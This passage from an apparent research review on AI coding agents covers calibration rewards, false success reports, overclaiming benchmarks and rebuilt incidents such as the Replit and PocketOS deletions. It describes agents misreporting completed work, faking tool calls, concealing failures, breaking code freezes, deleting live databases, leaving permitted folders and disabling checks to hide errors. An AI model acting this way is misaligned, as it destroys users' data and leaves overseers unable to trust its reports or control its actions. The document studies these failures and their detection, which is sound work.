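For an irreversible command, the penalty can be far larger. Suppose the web shop's reset script saves the user five minutes if it runs on the test server, but causes 40 hours of recovery work if it runs on the live one. Then *c* is 2,400/5 = 480, and the agent should run the script only if it is more than 99.8% sure it is on the test server. For a command that only lists files, *c* is almost zero and a guess does no harm. A single penalty for a whole task cannot reflect this difference.

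The agent can usually also check before it acts. As in the first section's example, a check is worthwhile when the time it takes is worth less than the damage it prevents on average. Five minutes are worth one point here, so a one-minute check uses 0.2 points' worth of time and is worthwhile when the doubt about the server exceeds 0.2/480, or about 0.04%. If *c* is zero, this check is never worthwhile.

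A score of 1 or 0 still rewards some checks. Running the project's tests before submitting raises the chance of passing, and so does looking up the right server when the task cannot succeed on the wrong one. The score does not reward checks that only prevent unscored damage. If an agent trains in a disposable container and the tests cover only the requested change, emptying a neighbouring database does not lower its score. Asking the user a question does not raise the score either if the training has no user to answer it. These conclusions follow from how the score is calculated, but using them to explain a particular commercial agent's behaviour is an inference, because it depends on how the developer scored the training tasks.

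The arithmetic also concerns what an agent does, not how confident it says it is. A score of 1 or 0 does not depend on stated confidence, so an agent that claims 90% on every task loses no points for it. In Barkan's contracts, the decisions were nearly rational given the estimates behind them, but those estimates were too high, so a habit of attempting everything cannot fully explain the overconfidence.

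### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to benchmarks. They examined ten widely used ones and found that nine, including SWE-bench, grade each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will score higher on such a benchmark than an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, because some of the guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues argue that because developers compete on these scores, they end up optimizing their models to guess.

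Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the formula from the previous section solved for the penalty, so a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 points and one of 0.75 gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2). They want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the scores that reward guessing.

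The rule works only if the model's estimates are roughly right. In Kaddour's study, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate but achieved 35%. At a threshold of 0.5, its estimate would imply an average gain of 0.46 points per task if it submitted every patch, but it would actually lose 0.30. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme ignores the severity of errors, so a patch that fails a test would receive the same penalty as one that empties a database.

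*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this diagnosis, arguing that hallucination is built into the structure of these models and that incentives change only how it appears. The paper relies heavily on its authors' earlier work for this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger mathematical claim by Xu and colleagues, that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. An agent could likewise avoid every harmful command by refusing to run any. Neither objection settles how much doubt should make an agent stop, and a reward could still influence that threshold even if some errors are unavoidable.

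The argument about benchmarks is mostly theoretical, and a direct test of a related behaviour, inventing citations, gave a mixed result. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models at several stages of training 900 questions about court cases, medicine and other research. A third of the questions had no correct source to cite. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in most of the base models.

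We would expect this increase if training had rewarded answers that look well supported. However, before collecting the data, Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be largest where inventing a source was most tempting, and it was not. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may invent sources simply because the prompt asks for some. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and notes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

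### A reward for honest probabilities

An experiment of that kind exists for stated confidence. It uses the Brier score from the first section, which has a useful property. If a task succeeds with probability *p* and the model states *q*, the average penalty is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\,(q-Y)^2 &= p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 \\
&= (q-p)^2 + p\,(1-p)
\end{aligned}$$

The second term does not depend on *q*, so the penalty is lowest when the model states exactly *p*. This result depends on squaring the difference. If the penalty were the plain distance between *q* and the outcome, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time would do best by always claiming 0%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time by always claiming 100%.

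Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted this penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

A model could avoid the penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, but it would earn nothing. An honest model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. This result holds for penalties with a suitable upper limit. It fails for the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, because the penalty for a confident mistake can be so large that a deliberately wrong answer earns more.

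The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question needs two relevant paragraphs. The researchers removed neither, one or both, each for a third of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They trained one copy with the usual reward of 1 or 0 and another with the Brier term. They also tested an alternative that needs more compute, training a second model to predict when the first was right. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other question sets.

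| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

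The model trained with the usual reward must have given a confidence near 100% on almost every question. Its ECE of 0.37, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.5 are exactly what a model would get if it gave 100% every time and answered 63% of questions correctly. On HotpotQA, its ECE was still better than the base model's, but only because it got more answers right. On the other datasets, where its accuracy barely rose, its calibration got worse.

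The Brier term made the stated confidence informative with little or no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with the usual reward, and on the other datasets it was 2.3 points higher. A forecaster that always gave the model's success rate as its confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24, so the trained model's 0.21 is a modest improvement. On math problems, accuracy was 72.7% with the Brier term and 72.9% without it, and ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

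In one variant, Damani and colleagues had a copy of the model imitate 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before the reinforcement learning on mathematics. This copy had the best calibration, but it answered only 43.8% of questions on other subjects correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model trained with the usual reward. They suspect that the imitation made the model forget other skills.

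The reward was the main cause of the improvement. The model trained with the Brier term also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before each number, but this analysis explained little of the change. Asking the model with the usual reward for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the model with the Brier term kept an ECE of 0.09 when it had to skip the analysis.

The result supports Kalai's view that rewards shape confidence, but it also gives the critics some support. The model with the Brier term still got 38% of the questions wrong. It made about as many mistakes as before but was less sure of them. This helps a user who reads the confidence number before approving a command, but it makes no difference in a harness that runs every command regardless. The reward also does not train a model to stop, because the expected reward for attempting, *p*², is above zero at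 any chance of success, while stopping gets zero. Someone therefore has to add the threshold for dangerous commands. The ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is also still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge.

### Calibrating agents

An agent finds out whether its steps led to success only when the task ends, whereas an answer to a single question can be graded immediately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore trained an agent to state, with every action, the probability that the whole task would succeed. The agent attempted each task six times, and a Brier reward scored every probability it stated during an attempt against that attempt's final result. The agent also earned a reward for succeeding.

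The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Training lowered ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. In the first three steps, the AUROC of stated confidence rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward version. It rose by about 0.02 in a control that rewarded the agent only for stating its confidence in the right format. Hathidara trained each version only once, so differences between them may be due to chance.

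Most of the improvement came from recognizing hard tasks. From its first step, the trained agent could tell which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. For a coding agent, this would mean knowing that database repairs often go wrong, but not noticing that the current repair is about to run on the live server. Preventing the wrong-target deletions would have required noticing the problem in the particular attempt.

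A separate experiment with recorded attempts shows that such results can mislead. Training raised the AUROC of confidence from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in two text games and a simulated web shop. But in both games, a simple formula based only on the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained confidence. Part of the apparent foresight therefore only reflected how far along the attempt was. After Hathidara controlled for these two quantities, the trained agent still ranked steps better than chance (0.63 to 0.81), while the untrained agent hardly did.

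The same experiment gives another reason to distrust fluency. Before training, the certainty of the agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. During training, the stated confidence improved, while the token probabilities became much more concentrated. In two of the environments, their certainty was then higher on steps from failed attempts than on steps from successful ones (AUROC 0.40 and 0.43).

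*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) adapts Damani's reward to agents that call tools such as search, and warns that confidence can collapse during such training. At a stated confidence of *q*, a success earns 2*q* − *q*² and a failure earns −*q*², a difference of 2*q*. If an agent meets many hard tasks and learns to state 0% confidence, it therefore gains nothing by succeeding. The paper proposes a different reward, under which every success earns more than every failure by a fixed margin, and reports that this improves calibration, including when search results are noisy.

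These experiments show that training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. They do not cover large models, shell commands or irreversible actions. Neither reward teaches an agent to ask the user before acting. Training an agent to ask would require either a real or simulated user whose answers raise the agent's score, or a penalty for damage that makes asking worthwhile.

### Other explanations

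None of these experiments links a specific deletion to a reward. The agent at PocketOS may have guessed because its training rewarded attempts, but several other explanations fit the same actions.

Missing context is the simplest explanation. The volume's ID did not show what the volume was for, so even an agent with perfectly calibrated general knowledge could have misjudged it. This explains why the agent was wrong, but not why it went ahead without checking. It could have picked up that habit from human writing. Tutorials and shared scripts seldom include a step to confirm which server the reader is on, and a model that imitates them will seldom check either, even if its training never rewarded guessing.

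Human raters' preferences may also contribute to overconfidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and models trained on these ratings pick up the preference. This effect would also come from rewards, but changing how benchmarks grade code would not remove it. It more readily explains the tone of a closing message than a skipped check, which a rater may never see.

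An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train two copies of a coding agent on the same tasks, penalizing only one for damage outside the task, and then run both in matched environments with and without a hazard. If only the penalized copy checked the server before running the script, the reward would be the cause. If both checked once the prompt named the server, missing context would explain more.

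## Reporting success that did not happen

A coding agent usually ends a task with a message about what it did. The basic agent loop does not check this message, yet a user who did not follow the work often has no other information about the result. A false success is a report that the task is done when the state of the environment shows that it is not. If another agent continues the work, it may treat the report as accurate and write a script that depends on unfinished work.

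### How an honest report can be false

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a program that failed because its database lacked some tables. The agent added calls to a routine for creating tables and wrote that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had added the calls, but it had only inferred that the tables would exist.

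A weak test can mislead in the same way. In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin, ran a test that passed in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that the plugin should now start normally. But the test used a mock client instead of the real program, and the plugin still hung when the user tried it.

Sometimes the agent reads the state but never changes it. Suppose a user asks an agent to order the items in a shopping cart, and the agent sends these requests:

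```
GET  /shop/cart
GET  /shop/payment_cards
POST /report            status=success
```

A GET request reads data, and a POST request submits it. The agent looked at the cart and the payment card and reported success, but it never sent the POST request that places the order. No request failed, so the trajectory contains no error message showing that the report was false.

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 such claims from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In each case, a user challenged the claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one category.

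| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after 225 tests passed but the agent pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One audio component named as the cause of silence, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version called "healthy" on the basis of a check of the old one |

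These cases cannot show how common the problem is, because users had already noticed it in each one. So the researchers also took one report from each of 435 randomly chosen sessions. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more. A wrong file count was enough to include a report in the 162, so 37% is not the rate at which agents falsely reported success. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than having both label the reports independently.

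### Claiming to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a claim that is easy to check against an agent's own records. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents review a set of files and report how they did it. The five scenarios include a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit into each model's prompt. The researchers count a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

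By this lenient standard, twelve models left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete runs, the models reported a complete review 53% of the time, did not mention the gap 27% of the time, and disclosed it 20% of the time. The table gives percentages of all runs for six of the models.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
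|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the file sets larger and more complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Another language model sorted the reports into the categories.

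Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which requires an intention to mislead. Graders that see only the final report may favor one that claims the work is complete over one that admits a gap. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. OpenAI traced false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding an honest admission of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews. However, these reviews could have been finished, so the lesson from impossible tasks may not have carried over.

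### What would point to deception

If an agent reads 40 of 60 files and reports that it has read them all, its trajectory contradicts the report. The agent may have lost count or written the sentence that usually ends a review. To call the report deceptive, an investigator needs evidence that the agent had registered that some files were unread when it wrote the message.

The clearest evidence that a model knowingly reported a false success is earlier reasoning text that acknowledges the truth. OpenAI describes such a case from internal use in its GPT-5.6 system card, a document about the model's tests and risks. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not, according to the monitoring system's summary. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script had simply been given the expected result.

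Actions that serve only to hide something also suggest that an agent knows its report is false, since an agent that believed its report would have no reason to alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A controlled test could also help by changing only whether the agent expects someone to check its work. If the agent admitted gaps when it expected a check and concealed them when it did not, losing count could not explain the difference.

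The absence of such evidence proves much less. In tests with broken tools, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often recognised the problem and sometimes included a plan to disclose it, but the final answer could still present unverified work as complete. Someone reading only the reasoning would have seen nothing wrong. OpenAI also writes that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer its behaviour from its reasoning. Researchers can examine the model's internals instead. *Section 4a*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of concealment during rule-breaking even when the written reasoning showed none.

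### False success in two benchmarks

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the final state of the environment in two benchmarks. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and a program checks whether each run ends in the state the task requires. Of 9,876 published runs with eight models, 1,730 failed. Advani searched the last message of each failed run for claims such as "has been processed" and admissions such as "unable to". This search classified 36% of the failures as false successes, 44% as honest failures and the rest as unclear. Its results matched human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200 clear cases.

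The second benchmark, AppWorld, contains simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, which coding agents operate through requests like those in the cart example. At the end of a run, the agent records either "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Separate tests check the state of the apps. Two of the four agent designs recorded success whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that recorded nothing. Of the remaining 1,879 failures, the agents had recorded success in 1,425, or 75.8%.

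The 75.8% figure is a share of failed runs, but a user usually wants to know how often a reported success is false. By the paper's counts, the two remaining designs recorded success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false. Another 1,042 of their runs stopped without recording anything. If these also count as failures, false successes drop from 75.8% to about 49% of failures. All four models in this part date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

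On tau2-bench, the share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, it ranged from 67% to 89%, with DeepSeekCoder the highest. Qwen3-Max-Thinking misreported failures even with a reasoning mode. It reasoned that the requested action should have worked, then told the customer that it had.

False successes made up 3% of failures in the phone company's tasks, compared with 45% in the airline's and 48% in the shop's. The simulated customer in the phone company's tasks can check the state independently, which may have exposed false claims early. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one set of tasks allows this check and it may also differ from the others in other ways.

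### Catching false reports automatically

A company that runs thousands of agents cannot check every result by hand, so it may ask another language model to judge the results. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether agents had completed their tasks in runs from tau2-bench. The best combination of judge and prompt separated false from true successes with an AUROC of only 0.64. Telling the judges exactly what the task required did not help.

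The judges relied heavily on tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with confident closing language than for runs in which the agent admitted failure. Some gap is reasonable because an agent that admits failure is usually right, but the judges could hardly tell confident messages that followed real success from those that followed failure.

Advani then trained simple classifiers on labelled runs to detect false success from counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words. On tau2-bench, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks not in the training data. For AppWorld, Advani used the agent's sequence of requests instead of words. Reading the same data repeatedly without changing anything suggested false success, while repeated attempts to place an order suggested that the agent would admit failure. The best classifier reached an AUROC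 of 0.95.

The classifier's 0.95 is less useful than it sounds, because the AppWorld data contained no successful runs. The classifier separated failures that the agent had reported as successes from failures that it had admitted, which anyone can do by reading the recorded status. Users need to know which reported successes are real, and this test does not measure that. The comparison with judges on AppWorld has the same flaw. The judges had to say whether each of 200 tasks was complete, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would have given the same answer every time and scored 0.5, so the best judge's 0.54 does not show that it judged badly.

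Another of Advani's comparisons unfairly favours the classifier. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes with the tau2-bench classifier and only 13% with the best judge. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test data and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, reviewing a tenth of the runs can catch at most about 22% of the false successes, even with a perfect judge. AUROC does not depend on this mix, so it is the fairer comparison, and the classifier still scores higher, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

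However, the classifier works less well in a domain it wasn't trained on. When trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse, it scored about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to 0.83. Testing on an unfamiliar model lowered the score less, to an average of 0.91. A coding agent's commands vary from project to project more than a shop's requests do, so a company would probably need labelled runs from its own projects.

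Newer judges may also do better than Advani's. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that picks out each claim in a report and looks for evidence in the trajectory behind it. On 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Advani's judges were older and had a broader question to answer, and no experiment has separated the effects of these two differences.

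The same researchers wrote the detector's instructions and the labelling rules, so part of its score reflects agreement about what counts as unsupported. The detector is also given only the trajectory, so it would probably accept a report that all photos had been copied safely if the checksums matched, as they did for the empty iCloud placeholders described earlier.

### After harm, and in the developers' own tests

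In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, a program checked the environment for damage after each session. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37%). These figures do not distinguish between an agent that missed the damage and one that saw it and denied it. The first can be sincere, as when an agent deletes the originals of iCloud placeholders without noticing the loss, but the second would be much more serious. The difference matters little to users deciding whether to check a backup, because neither report warns them of the damage.

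OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5, had each model write the next reply, and used a model to look for misbehaviour. The company used a loose threshold for significance and did not correct for the number of behaviours it compared, so the difference could be partly chance.

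The same card gives less information about coding. It lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviours of coding agents and rates it as usually low in severity, but its main comparison covers only severe cases, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol had more of those than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports about half as many higher-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Neither comparison shows whether agents falsely claim completion less often.

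According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 scores "false completion claims", as does its card for Claude Sonnet 5. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents, helpers to which it delegates work, without verifying them. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, describes a review of 886 internal sessions that found skipped checks and guesses stated as facts. The review shows that these failures occur, but estimating how often they occur would require knowing how Anthropic chose the sessions.

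### What a confession is worth

After an incident, some users ask the agent why it acted as it did and publish the answer. Crane's post and Live Science's article both took their titles from the PocketOS agent's reply. The model writes such a reply after the fact, in response to an accusation, and the reply does not record what caused the command, though readers may take it for testimony. Another model given the same trajectory and the same angry question could probably write an equally convincing apology.

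Parts of a confession can still be useful because an investigator can check them. If an agent writes that it never checked which environments used a volume, the investigator can search the trajectory for such a check. But the trajectory may contain no evidence for or against the agent's claim that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent could have made that guess before running the command, or the model could have supplied it later as the most plausible reason for a deletion that now looks reckless.

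Agents' admissions of error need checking, even when they concern plain facts. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected when challenged. For 56 of them, the records did not show the relevant state of the work, so the admission was unconfirmed. Some of these agents may have given in to a user who was wrong. Agents' explanations of causes are even less reliable. In 25 of the 339 claims that the researchers could classify, the agent had presented an untested cause of a technical problem as established.

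Wang and colleagues therefore did not rely on the agents' own accounts. They returned a session to the moment before the harmful step, changed one thing, and let the same model choose again. If removing a phrase from the user's request usually prevents the deletion, the phrase contributed to it, whatever the agent says later. A user with a saved trajectory and an offline copy of the environment could run a similar test, though one attempt proves little because the model's choices vary.

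### How people read confident reports

Smyth and colleagues cite two studies of how people judge a model's output. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found that an assertive tone can make answers seem more factual without making them so. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing evaluators without an equal gain in correctness. A developer who can run the program has a better test than tone, but someone who delegates a task to save time may not run it.

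True details can also make an agent's false report of success convincing. In the wrong-repository case, the 225 passing tests and the push were both real. A reader who checked either one would have confirmed it, but the changes were not where the user had asked for them. The user noticed only because the original page still showed conflicts.

After users challenged a false claim, the median case took three more messages from them and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time. The average was 12.7 minutes because some cases took much longer. A language model labelled 40% of the users' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in other sessions. These figures leave out false reports that users accepted, and the damage from those may surface much later.

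For OverclaimBench, researchers planted defects in the files that agents were asked to review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users at least knew that some files still needed review.

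## What public incidents show about harm and its causes

Public reports of damage by AI agents show which kinds of harm occur in ordinary work. They rarely show why the agent did it, because the people affected can only guess and the agent's own explanation is unreliable. To test the suspected causes, researchers have begun to rebuild incidents offline, remove one feature of the environment and see whether current models still cause the damage.

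### Two collections of incidents

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an AI agent's action caused harm or served an attacker. The collection covers agents of all kinds, including assistants that delete emails or send money. Language models compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's account of the failure. The models corrected 76 records, usually a number, a date or a model's name, and found two that contradicted their sources. One came from a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

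The researchers then kept the 199 incidents that they could verify, that resulted from an action the agent had chosen, and that they could reproduce without training a model. Of these, 72 did harm in real use. Most of the rest were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products. An attacker was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations, but 62 of the 72 cases in real use involved no attacker. The most common harm in real use was data loss, with 32 cases. The table gives the four most common causes.

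| Cause | What the agent did | Cases in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient, account or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task to reach its goal | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule, such as a ban on changes | 7 |

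Each incident has one cause in this scheme, the one closest to the agent's decision, and unchecked authority applies only if nothing else fits. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent chose the wrong volume and held a token that could delete anything in the account, but the case would count only as a wrong target. The figure of 21 therefore leaves out cases where missing limits made another mistake worse. Language models assigned the causes. When another model relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause in 55, so the difference between 23 and 21 means little.

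In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked only at coding tools and found many failures that were less dramatic. They started with 16,586 GitHub issues (public problem reports from users) for 13 models and tools. They used three language models to narrow these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures in ordinary use. Al Hasan and Biswas sorted the failures into 33 types, and one issue can belong to several.

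| Type of failure | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint or instruction | 221 | Changed settings after the user had allowed only new code |
| Destroyed data, code or files | 134 | Deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session |
| Bypassed access limits | 100 | Left its permitted folder and edited another project |
| Lost track of the project's state | 89 | Relied on notes that were eight days out of date |
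| Claimed an action without evidence | 86 | Said it had undone a change that was still there |
| Exposed secrets | 44 | Read passwords from a local file and sent them to an outside service |
| Broke the development set-up | 24 | Reorganised folders that other programs depended on |

The study rates 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. It records data loss in 170, some system degradation in 411, and financial loss to the user in 48.

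Some of these costs stay hidden for a long time. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset of 35 megabytes. The agent did not check the size of the data or the prices. It chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and created services the developer already had. The set-up raised no warning, so the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. A suitable set-up would have cost about $30.

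Another developer told an agent to add code to a live web service without changing anything that already existed. The agent changed a settings file anyway, and the service no longer started. The agent also added a software library without checking that it worked on the company's hosting platform, and the library crashed the live service. The developer had to restore an earlier version and reported losing several hours, as well as features that had worked before.

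An agent can also make an error message disappear without fixing the error. In one issue, an agent disabled the code that checked data types because it was producing errors. The program then ran, but wrong data would go unnoticed until it caused trouble elsewhere.

A few of the recorded impacts may never have happened. The paper's example of losing working features is the agent that relied on old notes, but that agent had only planned to replace a working login system.

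### Why the counts give no failure rate

A user might want to know how often an agent does damage per task. Neither collection can answer this, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. If *N* is the number of tasks, *h* the share that end in harm, and *q* the share of harmful tasks that someone reports publicly, the expected number of reports is

$$R = N \times h \times q$$

The collections give only the number of reports, *R*. Suppose users report one in every ten tasks that cause harm. Ten reports could then come from one million tasks with a failure rate of one in 10,000, or from ten million tasks with a rate of one in 100,000.

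Trends in public incidents are also hard to interpret. In the collection by Wang and colleagues, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also used them more, and news coverage may have encouraged victims to speak up. Even the number of public incidents depends on what counts as one. Another catalogue, the Agent Incident Registry, has 487 records of agent incidents and lists 92 safety failures without an attacker.

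Comparisons between tasks are also unreliable. Fixing bugs and setting up systems account for over 65% of the GitHub failures, and Al Hasan and Biswas infer that the risk grows with an agent's power to change things. That is plausible, but users may also ask for these tasks most often. They acknowledge elsewhere that their data cannot give a failure probability for any task. The high share of severe failures is unsurprising, since few people publicly report harmless mistakes. Many of the examples come from Claude Code, which they attribute to the tool's popularity and active issue page. Failures that companies repair privately are missing from the data.

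### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online service where people without programming experience can have an agent build and publish software. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it daily. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts. At first he was enthusiastic and did not mind spending $607.70 beyond his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days. On 18 July he complained that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and false reports, including one about a test.

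He then found that the agent had deleted the live database. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies by the agent's own count, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in an X post quoted by Fortune, writing that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database".

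The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database and that all earlier versions were gone. He tried the rollback the next day and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback undoes. A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

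On 20 July he tried again to impose a freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. He also learned that Replit could not guarantee that a unit test, a small automatic check of one part of a program, would run without deleting a database. He concluded that users had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent's prompt contained the rule, but the platform still let the agent change the live data. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollbacks and add a planning-only mode.

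None of these articles includes the command that deleted the records. The agent wrote that it had run database commands without permission after "panicking" because some queries returned nothing. Like other confessions, this is weak evidence of the cause. The queries may really have returned nothing, and the agent may then have wrongly assumed that the database held nothing worth keeping. The test problem suggests that the agent may instead have been wrong about a command, running an ordinary check without knowing that it would wipe live data.

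### Rebuilding an incident without its hazard

Wang and colleagues treat a report like this as a claim that one feature of the environment, the hazard, made the harm more likely. For the Replit incident, the hazard they chose was a database that the tests share with the live site. In their offline version of the incident, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search for executives, and the system prompt declares a code freeze. The project's `README.md` says that the tests and the live site use the same database. The test setup recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its repair wipes all 1,206 live records.

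The matched control has the same task, files and freeze, but its tests create their table in a temporary database. Running the tests is therefore just as useful to the agent and does no harm. After each session, a program checks whether the live records still exist. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities of harm:

$$\tau_M = \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard present}] - \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard removed}]$$

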